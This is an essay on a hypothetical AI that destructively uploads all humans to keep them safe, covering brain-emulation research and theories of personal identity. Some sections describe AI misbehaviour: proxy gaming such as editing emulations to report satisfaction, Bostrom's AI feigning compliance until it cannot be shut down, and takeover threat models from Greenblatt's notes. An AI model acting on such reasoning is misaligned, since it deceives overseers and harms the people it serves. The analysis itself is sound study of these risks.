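# Uploading All of Humanity: Survival, Replacement or Death

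## The scenario and the ideas needed to judge it

Uploading is a hypothetical procedure that produces an emulation of a particular person, which is software that reproduces the working of that person's brain closely enough to behave as the person would. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a choice for an individual, who may be old, ill or curious. If very powerful AI is developed, everyone might be uploaded without choosing it.

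Suppose that an AI is instructed to keep humanity safe and is able to scan every living human brain. It scans all eight billion people, destroying each brain in the process, and starts an emulation of each person in a simulated world much like ours. The emulations remember the lives of the people who were scanned, and the AI reports that nobody has died. One could call the outcome a rescue, the replacement of humanity by something else, or the death of everyone. Because the AI obtained informed consent from no one, this is a case of imposed uploading. Someone who wants to excuse it may appeal to endorsement on reflection, the approval that people would give after learning all the facts and thinking the matter through. A more awkward possibility is that human values yield no verdict, meaning that there is no determinate answer as to whether the outcome serves or destroys human interests.

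The AI in the story doesn't need to hate people. It only needs to be an optimizer, a system that searches for and brings about the state of the world that scores highest on its objective. A program that reroutes a firm's trucks to save fuel is also an optimizer, though a much less powerful one. Such a system usually scores a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. The number of people alive is a fairly good proxy for the safety of humanity under ordinary conditions. But according to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it under strong optimization. For example, a hospital under pressure to reduce deaths on its wards can do so by sending dying patients home. In a perverse instantiation, a system satisfies a stated goal in a way that the people who set it would reject,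 such as eliminating disease by killing the patients. Uploading everyone might score well on "keep people alive" because software is easier to protect than bodies. It is less clear that this would be a perverse instantiation, because some of the people who set the goal might accept the result.

### Three procedures

The AI would have to choose an uploading method, and the choice affects what we can truthfully say about the people afterwards. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three methods, which differ in what happens to the original brain.

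A destructive scan destroys the brain in the process of reading it. In Chalmers's version, someone freezes the brain and records, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. The records go into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave, and running the model might produce an emulation of the original brain. Chalmers reports that many people believe this form may become feasible first, and current practice also suggests this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the mapping of synapses (the contacts between neurons) as inherently destructive. Laboratories chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections one after another.

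A non-destructive scan leaves the living brain intact, so the person and the emulation coexist. Chalmers imagines a descendant of functional MRI precise enough to record the dynamics of neurons and synapses, and he concedes that no such technology was on the horizon. If the AI had used this method, its report that nobody had died would be true on any view, at least on the day of the scan. Eight billion biological people and their eight billion emulations would then have claims to the same lives, and much would depend on what the AI did next with the biological people.

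Gradual replacement exchanges the parts of a working brain, one after another, for artificial parts with the same function. In Chalmers's example, nanotransfer, a tiny device enters the brain, attaches itself to a single neuron, and learns its connections and how to simulate its behavior. Once the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the head. It then moves to another neuron and repeats the procedure until every neuron has been replaced. The person could stay conscious throughout, without anyone ever switching off the brain.

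Chalmers also considers reconstructing people from records such as brain scans, video, their writings and the testimony of acquaintances. A superintelligent AI might use this method to include the dead in its uploading project.

### Four questions

People arguing about uploading often conflate four questions: whether the emulation works, whether it is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and whether being the same person matters. The emulations' behavior is mainly evidence that they work, even though the announcement that nobody has died sounds like an answer to all four questions.

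Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs, whereas an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but its answer about a childhood memory that the diary omits will probably be made up. A true emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Chalmers describes the ideal case as a functional isomorph, in which a computational element duplicates the input and output behavior of each neuron and of anything else in the brain that makes a difference. He notes that no program could be such an isomorph if some part of the brain behaves in a way that a computer cannot calculate.

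Some theories tie consciousness to causal organization and others tie it to living tissue, so an emulation might pass every behavioral test and still have no experiences. If it has none, the case for survival mostly fails. Chalmers allows that he might in some sense still exist as such an upload, but only in "a sort of zombified existence."

Even if the emulation is conscious, it does not follow that it is the person who was scanned. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, which is different from being exactly alike. Two mugs from one production line may match exactly, yet there are two of them, and dropping one leaves the other whole. A mug that loses a chip from its rim is still the same mug, although it is no longer just like it was. Chalmers makes the point about people by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same organization and conscious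 states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. So perfect likeness is not enough for identity, and anyone who calls an emulation the original person needs a further claim.

Philosophers disagree about what the further claim should be. Some appeal to psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at different times. A good emulation could plausibly continue those chains. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does, so they will think that a destructive scan kills the person, however well the software performs.

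The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival, where "what matters" is whatever gives a person reason to care about a future being as they care about themselves. On his view, as Chalmers presents it, a person can be related in the way that matters to two successors at once without being identical to either. Someone who accepts this can agree that the emulations are not identical to the eight billion people and still deny that anything terrible has happened to those people.

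These distinctions also matter outside philosophy. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of humans in the hope of later recovery. As a group, they considered emulation the revival method most likely to be developed first, but they disagreed about whether it would count as revival. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warns that a working emulation might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one might not be the person whose brain it copies. He then assumes that emulations work, are conscious and keep their identity in order to address a different problem.

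### How far brain emulation has come

By late 2026 researchers had complete wiring maps of a few very small nervous systems and rough working models of some of them. Such a map, called a connectome, records the neurons and where they touch. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten maps of its nervous system. Researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly in 2024. It has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and other teams released version 1.0 of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

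Mouse and human reconstructions cover only small pieces of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the largest dense reconstruction in the mouse was a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human one was about a cubic millimeter of temporal cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. A whole human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and images of one at synaptic resolution would fill at least two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes). The AI in the story would have to scan eight billion brains.

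Simulating a brain takes more than a map of its connections, as a fly model published in 2024 by Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley shows. Each simulated neuron accumulates current, fires when it reaches a threshold, and resets. The map shows which cells connect and how many contacts each pair has, and the model uses the number of contacts as the strength of the connection. The type of each synapse comes from another program's estimate of its chemical transmitter. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the researchers stimulated the simulated sugar sensors, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that unfolds the proboscis, as it does when a real fly tastes something sweet. Researchers then tested the model's predictions in live flies by activating the cells it had picked out, and Троицкий вариант — Наука reports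 that some of the predictions held and others failed.

That is impressive for so crude a model. But fruit flies feed by instinct, while uploading a person requires that person's own memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?* that the fly result does not address such memories. The videos that followed the September release, in which hobbyists connected the male fly's map to Minecraft, Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, do not address them either. "We have not uploaded flies," Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* He looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of those he could trace lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

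For larger brains, computing power has advanced further than knowledge of how to simulate them. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that their JUPITER machine could run a network as large as the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but this network is not a copy of any person's cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny as saying that researchers can build simulations the size of a brain without being able to simulate the brain. A review from the University of Warwick identifies measurement as the main obstacle.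 Electron microscopy generally needs fixed tissue, so it cannot follow a living person's brain as it changes, according to The Brighter Side of News's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Stanford still plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data that scientists have yet to collect, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its feasibility.

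Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all of them. They also consider it unsettled which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and neuroscientists' predictions reflect this uncertainty. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists to imagine an animal's brain with its structure ideally preserved, and to estimate the probability that someone could in theory use it to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behavior. The median answer was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the electrical activity of that brain's cells. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of emulating a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10 percent chance of emulating a human by 2075.

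These figures warrant caution because only 12.1 percent of the memory specialists and 7.3 percent of the larger group responded, and one author works for a foundation that promotes biostasis. However, the invitation did not mention emulation, which should have limited how many enthusiasts it attracted. The medians also hide disagreement. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 75 percent and 10 percent.

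People close to the 2025 report give more hopeful dates. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, report co-author Maximilian Schons thinks the first human emulation is likely within the next few decades because brain maps are getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost at least $7 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to produce one in about five years for $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades, but this is hardly an independent estimate, because the article describes the same report, to which one of the institute's scientists contributed.

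None of these dates limit a superintelligent AI, which might manage what human laboratories cannot. Brains might also be impossible to copy, in which case there would be little to dispute, since the AI would have destroyed eight billion brains and replaced them with poor imitations. The rest of the argument therefore assumes that the emulations work and that each behaves as the original person would have.

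## Why an optimizer told to protect humanity might upload everyone

An optimizer told to protect people would probably begin as its makers hoped, by curing diseases and making cars safer, because those would be the best methods it had. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how this can change, using the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centers would be more effective. Its goal is the same, but it has more options. Mass uploading could also become an option only after the optimizer had been tested.

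Uploading is attractive because bodies are hard to protect for very long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has cured every disease and cut each person's risk of a fatal accident to one in a million per year. About 8,000 of the eight billion people would still die in the first year, and about 63 percent would be dead after a million years. Now suppose the AI stores each emulation at ten sites, each site has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, and the AI replaces lost copies every January. The chance of losing all ten copies of someone in the same year is one in 10³⁰. This figure is too optimistic because it treats the failures as independent, and a war or a software fault could reach every site. The emulations would probably still be much safer than bodies.

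Giving the AI a more modest goal might not help. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make at least one million paperclips and has apparently finished. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to keep recounting and inspecting the paperclips, and to build more computers to check its reasoning. An AI that must keep at least eight billion people alive would likewise have a reason to keep reducing whatever risk remained, and much of that risk would come from people's bodies. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects.

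### Four objectives

Developers train AI systems instead of writing a goal into them, so a real system's aims might not match any one sentence. But simple objectives show how much can depend on the wording.

Whether "minimize deaths" rules out a destructive scan depends on the definition of death and, under the ordinary medical definition, on the period over which the AI counts. Under that definition, scanning everyone causes eight billion deaths, which is close to the worst possible result for an AI that counts the deaths in a single year. But an AI that adds up deaths over all future time might choose the scan. Each living person can die only once, and at the accident rate above nearly all of them would die eventually. The scan would bring those deaths forward and, by ending biological births, prevent the deaths of all later generations. The AI could therefore scan everyone while agreeing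 that the scan kills them. It could also kill everyone without making any emulations, since this objective gives no credit for lives. If death instead means the permanent loss of someone's memories and character, a successful scan causes no deaths, and uploading is close to ideal.

The objective "keep every human mind running" favors uploading most. It doesn't specify what a mind must run on, and "running" describes software better than it describes people, since a person under deep anesthesia arguably has no mind running. The AI could treat anesthesia as a failure it should correct. Whether uploading meets the objective depends on whether "mind" refers to a pattern or to a particular thing. An emulation continues the pattern of memory and character. But if a mind is a particular thing that belongs to one brain, then eight billion minds stop during the scan and eight billion new ones start.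 The objective also doesn't specify a speed, so an emulation that experienced one second per century would satisfy it.

"Preserve *Homo sapiens*" is the only one of the four that uploading everyone would plainly violate. A species consists of organisms, and a destructive scan of all humans leaves no human organism alive. However, a species can survive the loss of nearly all its members, and the instruction doesn't set a minimum number. The AI could keep ten thousand people in a reserve, upload everyone else, and still comply. On a lenient reading of "preserve", a freezer of embryos might be enough, as a seed vault arguably preserves a plant species.

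If the AI's goal is to "maximize reported satisfaction", uploading is useful mainly because software is easy to change. A faithful emulation of a dissatisfied person would report dissatisfaction, so the AI would have a reason to edit it or replace it with a simpler program that reports complete satisfaction. Because the goal counts only reports, the AI can meet it without satisfying anybody. One reader of Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that if an AI took over and some aim concerning humans had ended up among its goals, the usual result would be crude simulated people praising its work around the clock.

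Aiming at happiness instead could still lead to uploading, as Bostrom illustrates with a series of repaired goals. An AI with the goal "make us smile" could paralyze our faces into permanent smiles. If the goal forbids direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is "make us happy", it can put electrodes in our pleasure centers. Bostrom points out that electrodes are a rather inefficient way to maximize pleasure. The AI could upload our minds, give them the digital equivalent of a drug that makes them ecstatic, record one minute of the experience, and repeat it forever on fast computers. At a million times the speed of a brain, the computers would run almost two years of bliss every minute.

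The example works only if the digital minds count as "us", a condition Bostrom states himself. It also requires each repetition of an identical minute to add more pleasure, which one could doubt. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI might do this even if it knew we didn't mean it, because its goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. That knowledge could even make things worse by helping the AI pretend to be doing what we meant until nobody can shut it down.

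### What it would cost to keep people

An AI might also upload people because keeping them any other way would take more resources. Unlike the AI in our story, the AI in this argument has usually seized power against its makers' intentions, and human survival is at most a minor aim for it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues that such an AI's rapid industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to spare them, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But he thinks the AI would lose very little by sparing them, mainly through delay, since distant galaxies pass out of reach while it waits.

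Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth or less. Keeping biological people alive in shelters while the AI ruined the planet would take an amount in between, and would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. He counts an upload as a death if the person would not accept it on reflection, so emulation doesn't necessarily save anyone by his standard.

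Suppose the AI will give up at most a fraction *w* of its resources for human survival. If *w* is smaller than what running emulations needs, it keeps nobody. If *w* is larger than what sheltering bodies needs, it can do either. The limit forces it to choose uploading only when *w* lies between these two amounts. On Greenblatt's figures, this range runs from about a trillionth to less than a billionth, a factor of less than a thousand.

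Greenblatt had earlier put the gap in cost at somewhere between nothing and a factor of a thousand. A commenter who replied thought it must be much wider. The commenter had not done a calculation, but found that range implausible for a comparison between feeding and housing people for countless generations and storing their scans without running them. Anyone who wanted people alive would presumably also want them to live decently, which would add to the cost.

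Greenblatt answered that the upkeep hardly matters. Even giving humanity a whole star after a few decades would use far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources. The delay that matters comes at the start, when the AI has to gather people either into shelters or for scanning. Both delays are small, and he considers them comparable. The AI could also build its industry at full speed until it was able to make shelters, and pause only while it moved people in. He acknowledges that his reply assumes a patient AI that doesn't especially want the matter near Earth.

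Another commenter supported uploading with a calculation. It assumed that a kilogram of matter can perform 10³⁵ operations per second and that a minimally comfortable person needs 8,000 kilograms of matter, or 100 times a body weight of 80 kilograms. On those assumptions, the matter needed for one person could do as much computation in one second as all existing computers could do in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that biological humans would have no chance after a takeover. But 8,000 kilograms each for eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. The estimate shows that bodies use matter very inefficiently by the standards of an ideal computer, but not that the amount would matter to an AI with many galaxies.

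Whether an AI would give up a small fraction of its resources to keep humans alive depends on how it cares about them. A third commenter objected that even a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI with preferences like these might take the galaxy and let everyone die. It might also be unwilling to run emulations, because even a thousandth of a galaxy like ours is about a hundred million stars. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that would lead the AI to give up the small fraction no matter how many resources it had. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

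If he is right about the gap, the case that a slightly caring AI would upload us is weaker than it first appears. Almost any AI with the resources to run emulations could also sustain bodies, so its choice would depend on why it was keeping people at all. Greenblatt expects much of the motive to be respect for what people want, and an AI with that motive would have little reason to scan someone who objects to save so few resources.

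His first critic gave two reasons for uploading that don't depend on the price. The AI might think it knows better than people do what they would want after a month of thought. It might also want to keep its options open, since it could later sell stored minds to a wider range of alien buyers, or rebuild the solar system if a buyer preferred that. The AI researcher Nate Soares, in a discussion under his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, also found it plausible that an AI would save our brain states and sell them to aliens. The second reason doesn't carry much weight because it relies so heavily on alien buyers. The first requires only that the AI be confident in its judgment of what people would want.

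All of these numbers are guesses. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and he doesn't derive the billionth or the trillionth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given similar figures in reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. The agreement between the two adds little support, because both were guessing informally. During the discussion, Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity from about 25 percent to about 35 percent.

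The dispute matters less for an AI whose main goal is to protect us, because it has no rival project that needs the galaxies. It would upload people because emulations are easier to keep safe, not to save resources, and that reason would remain even if bodies needed almost none.

### A missed goal and a disputed one

Mass uploading can look like an example of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their notation, each state of the world *s* has a true value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). The people in charge don't know enough to act on G, so they accept the states in which M reaches some threshold.

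The variant nearest to our case is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the world into states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between M and G. In one simple model, G = M + *x* when M is at most some level *a*, and G = M + *y* when M is higher. The proxy works well up to *a*, but somebody who has seen only that region cannot learn *y*.

Faked happiness fits this model well. Let M be the amount of smiling. Under ordinary conditions, people who smile more are often happier, but once an AI has paralyzed everyone's face into a smile, M is at its maximum and G is terrible. In the model, *y* is a large negative number, and nearly everyone who hears the story agrees with that, including people who disagree about what happiness is.

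Let M be the number of human minds running. Every human mind observed so far has come with a living human body. Someone who values the minds and someone who values the living organisms could therefore have agreed about nearly every case in history, but they disagree about the uploaded world. The first thinks that *y* equals *x* and nothing has gone wrong, while the second thinks that *y* is negative enough to wipe out almost all the value. An AI that learned human values from past choices would have trouble telling which of them to follow, because nobody has had to choose between a body and an emulation.

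Bostrom's bliss example combines both kinds of case. Someone who would gladly be an emulation can still be horrified by the endlessly repeated minute, so that horror is poor evidence that uploading itself misses the goal. The comments on Greenblatt's post show that people can still disagree about uploading without the loop. His first critic guessed that most fully informed people would not call uploading death, but that most people with their present beliefs would consider it closer to death than to survival. Soares does not count an AI as having spared us if it keeps only an "optimized" facsimile of humanity.

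The difference affects what anyone could do about the objective. Two engineers who learned that their AI planned to paralyze people's faces would both want to rewrite its goal. If it planned to upload everyone instead, one might add a requirement to keep people's bodies alive, and the other might oppose the change because it would expose people to needless danger. More careful measurement wouldn't settle the argument, since they could agree on every measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that G has a value in every state. If human values are not well defined for a world of emulations, that assumption fails, and neither engineer has a correct G to aim for.

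## The view that everyone would survive

People who think the scan would save everyone usually hold that a person is a mind, and that the AI would move eight billion minds to safer hardware. Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, traces this optimism to two assumptions. One is that a person continues to exist as long as the same mental life continues, whatever body supports it. The other is that mental states are patterns of information processing, which a computer can run as well as a brain can. "Roses are red" is the same sentence in ink, speech or Morse code, and on this view a mind could likewise change its medium without loss. The view also requires the emulations to be conscious, which we can assume for now.

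### Memory, continuity and cause

The idea that a person goes where the mind goes is at least as old as John Locke. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024) likens uploading to Locke's story of a prince whose soul, with its knowledge of his past life, enters the body of a cobbler. Locke thought that the person in the cobbler's body would be the prince and responsible for everything the prince had done.

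Locke based identity on memory, and his critic Thomas Reid showed that this cannot be right as it stands. Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the orchard. The general remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the orchard. If memory makes identity, the general is the boy, because the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but he is also not the boy, because he has forgotten the orchard.

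In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) repairs the theory with two definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a belief or desire. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when someone keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many of these connections as people ordinarily do. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general may have no direct connection to the boy in the orchard, but each day of his life is strongly connected to the day before, so the two are psychologically continuous. On Parfit's Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past exactly when the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

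Psychological continuity can last even when nearly all of a person's memories, beliefs and desires are replaced. Suppose that the AI replaces a random third of those belonging to an emulation called Ana every night. Two-thirds of her connections last until morning, which is more than half, so the chain of connections doesn't break. After two weeks she would have about 0.3 percent of her original psychology left, and she would still count as Ana. Parfit regards connectedness as more important than continuity, and this example suggests why. An AI that edited people to make them report more satisfaction could preserve their continuity while leaving almost nothing they had valued about themselves.

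Parfit's best-known test case is the teletransporter. When a traveler presses a button, a scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact states of all his cells. The record goes by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exact copy of his brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up there even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think that this is just a fast way to travel. Others think that the traveler dies when he presses the button and that someone exactly like him begins a life on Mars.

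Which of them is right depends partly on what has to cause the continuity. The Narrow version of the criterion requires the normal cause, which for memories is the continued existence of a particular brain, so the traveler dies, and so does everyone who undergoes a destructive scan. On the Wide version, any reliable cause is enough. A scanner that copies every brain accurately is unusual but reliable, so the man on Mars is the traveler. On the Widest version, any cause is enough. This would differ from the Wide version only if the AI's method were unreliable. If its scanner ruined 99 brains in 100 and happened to copy Ana's perfectly, she would survive on the Widest version but probably not on the Wide one.

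Applying this to uploading also requires accepting that the new body can be a computer. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that someone who can survive a move from one carbon body to another can survive a move from carbon to silicon, provided that computers can support thought, consciousness and whatever else is important about a person. Chalmers points out that teletransportation preserves the brain's physical organization, while uploading preserves only its functional organization, but he thinks the two raise closely related issues if we grant that uploads are conscious. So an emulation counts as the person on the Wide and Widest versions, but not on the Narrow one. Someone who requires a normal cause in order to rule out the nightly edits to Ana also rules out surviving the scan.

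Parfit doesn't think we need to choose among the versions. He imagines a blind person with artificial eyes, whose lens and tiny computer send the right signals down the optic nerve. We might refuse to call this seeing, because the cause is abnormal, but it would be just as good as seeing. He thinks continuity with an abnormal cause would likewise be as good as identity, which leads to his claim that identity is not what matters. This reasoning is less persuasive for survival than for sight, because we want eyes mostly for their results, while a person who fears the scanner is worried about something besides results.

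Walker tries to show that people already care more about their psychology than about their bodies. Suppose you learn that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and impair your intelligence. Aliens cannot prevent it, but they offer to make a molecule-for-molecule replica of you with healthy arteries, on the condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people Walker asked would keep the replica. He stipulates that the choice is entirely selfish, to exclude concern for one's family, and that you would rather live with the stroke than die. But the stipulation of selfishness could also change the answer, because a selfish person who believed that the replica was somebody else would choose the stroke. Walker concedes that not all of his opponents will be convinced.

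In another of Walker's stories, scientists discover that every night since our species began to evolve, alien machines have vaporized each human sleeper and substituted an exact copy, to protect us from a deadly radiation. Walker expects that most of us would conclude that we had nonetheless existed for years. Nobody would refuse to look after their children because someone else had given them life. The emulations would be in a similar position after the AI's announcement, and they would probably carry on with their lives too. But their confidence would be weak evidence that they had survived, because, as Gäb notes, his uploaded mind would claim to be him and vividly remember his past even if it were not him.

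### People as patterns

Walker thinks a person is, in one sense, a type. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers say the page contains twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but we can still read the play because it is a type, and any faithful copy is a token of it. Walker thinks bodily theories of identity are correct about person-tokens and psychological theories are correct about person-types. On this view, a destructive scan destroys the token, but the type continues in the emulation.

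He admits that this is a loss, but he thinks that immortality and enhancement could be worth it. His position implies that all eight billion types survive the AI's scan, but none of the tokens do. Someone who thinks that each of us is a token could accept this and conclude that the AI had killed eight billion people.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. He adds that the leading theories of identity treat the mind as a concrete particular, and he concludes that Chalmers's defense of uploading, which does not treat minds as abstract, is unsound. A continuity theorist could resist this, because the reasoning for survival can be stated without abstract objects. As the philosopher Eric Olson, a critic of the survival view, explains it, the emulation's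 mental properties resemble yours and are caused by them, in much the same way as your mental properties today resemble and are caused by yesterday's. It is harder to explain why this causal relation between particular things should make the emulation the same person as you.

If people are types, backups protect them very well. In Walker's example, a piano falls on your robotic body, and someone takes a new body out of the closet and loads a backup copy of you. Pauses would do no harm either. If the AI switched off every emulation for a century, the types would still exist, as *Hamlet* does between performances. Continuity theorists can agree that pauses are harmless, since the traveler to Mars is unconscious for an hour and his replica's mental life still follows from his own. Chalmers similarly compares reviving a preserved brain to waking up after a long coma.

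Backups are a harder case for a continuity theorist. Suppose the AI saves a copy of Ana on Monday, her emulation fails on Friday, and the AI loads the saved copy. The restored Ana continues Monday's Ana but has no memories or intentions from the rest of the week. One could compare this to a concussion that erases four days of memory. But if Friday's Ana knew the failure was coming, she could reasonably complain that nobody would remember anything she was thinking.

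The type view avoids her complaint only by being vague about what the type is. Shakespeare finished *Hamlet*, but Ana changes every day, so her patterns on Monday and Friday are not exactly alike. Walker needs a rule for how far a pattern can change and still be the same person's. Psychological continuity is the obvious candidate, but it would bring history and causes back into a theory that seemed not to need them.

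Another problem is that types are too durable. Parfit observes that a type, understood as an abstract entity like a number, could not cease to exist even if the universe did. On this understanding, all eight billion person-types would still exist even if an AI deleted every file. People presumably want some token of themselves to go on living and thinking, and if so, it matters which tokens are theirs.

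### The duplication argument

Parfit continues his story with a new scanner that leaves the traveler's body on Earth. The traveler steps out of the cubicle and learns that he can talk to himself on Mars over a video link. He also learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. His replica promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. It seems clear that these are two people, since the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself.

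Chalmers turns the same thought into an argument against surviving a destructive scan. He supposes that a computer runs an emulation of Dave while Dave's original brain and body remain intact, and he calls the two resulting beings BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would naturally regard himself as the original, with a claim to Dave's possessions and friends that DigiDave lacks. The argument then runs as follows:

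1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in non-destructive uploading, then DigiDave is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that Dave survives a destructive scan must reject one of the premises. The first premise is plausible because BioDave is still there, with the same body and brain as before. The second is plausible because the emulation could be identical in both cases, with the same data running on the same machine. The only difference is whether a brain elsewhere in the room is destroyed, and it is odd to think that destroying it could turn the emulation into Dave.

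Walker shows that the divergence of their experiences cannot fully explain why DigiDave and BioDave are different people. He imagines a thousand replicas who wake at the same instant in separate but identical rooms. At that moment they do not differ psychologically, but there are still a thousand of them.

Parfit's criterion already contains one reply, since it requires that the continuity has not branched. Under this no-rival clause, DigiDave is Dave when he is the only successor but not when he has a rival, so premise 2 is false. The first problem is that survival then depends on events that make no difference to the survivor. If Ana's emulation is running in Oslo and the AI starts another in Lima, the one in Oslo is no longer Ana, though she notices nothing. Applied strictly, the clause also implies that the original does not survive. On the Wide version, BioDave and DigiDave are both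 psychologically continuous with Dave, so the continuity has branched and neither of them is Dave. A harmless scan has therefore ended Dave's existence.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory handles that case better. A person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as the relation is close enough. Brown defends a version in which psychological, biological and spatio-temporal connections all count, and whoever has the most of them is you. When both BioDave and DigiDave exist, BioDave has more of these connections, so he is Dave. When the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer, so Dave survives as DigiDave. This matches what many people would say about the two cases, and Brown calls closest-continuer accounts "the least bad".

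But survival still depends on what happens to someone else, and Chalmers reports that some philosophers find this unacceptable. It also depends oddly on timing. Suppose one AI destroys each brain during the scan, and another destroys it five minutes after the emulation has started. Under this theory, the first AI has saved everyone. In the second case, BioDave was the closest continuer for five minutes, and then he died. A defender of the theory could say that DigiDave becomes Dave at that moment, but nothing about DigiDave has changed. If he doesn't become Dave, eight billion people have died because of the delay.

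Someone who rejects premise 1 can say that Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* argues for a view of this kind, branching identity, according to which Dave's stream of consciousness divides and continues in both his brain and the emulation. Many people assume instead that his stream stays in his brain and a new one begins in the emulation. Michael Cerullo, whose work Brown discusses, argues that the traditional theories cannot cope with uploading and that we should therefore allow personal identity to branch. The great advantage of this view is that DigiDave's status does not depend on whether anyone has destroyed BioDave.

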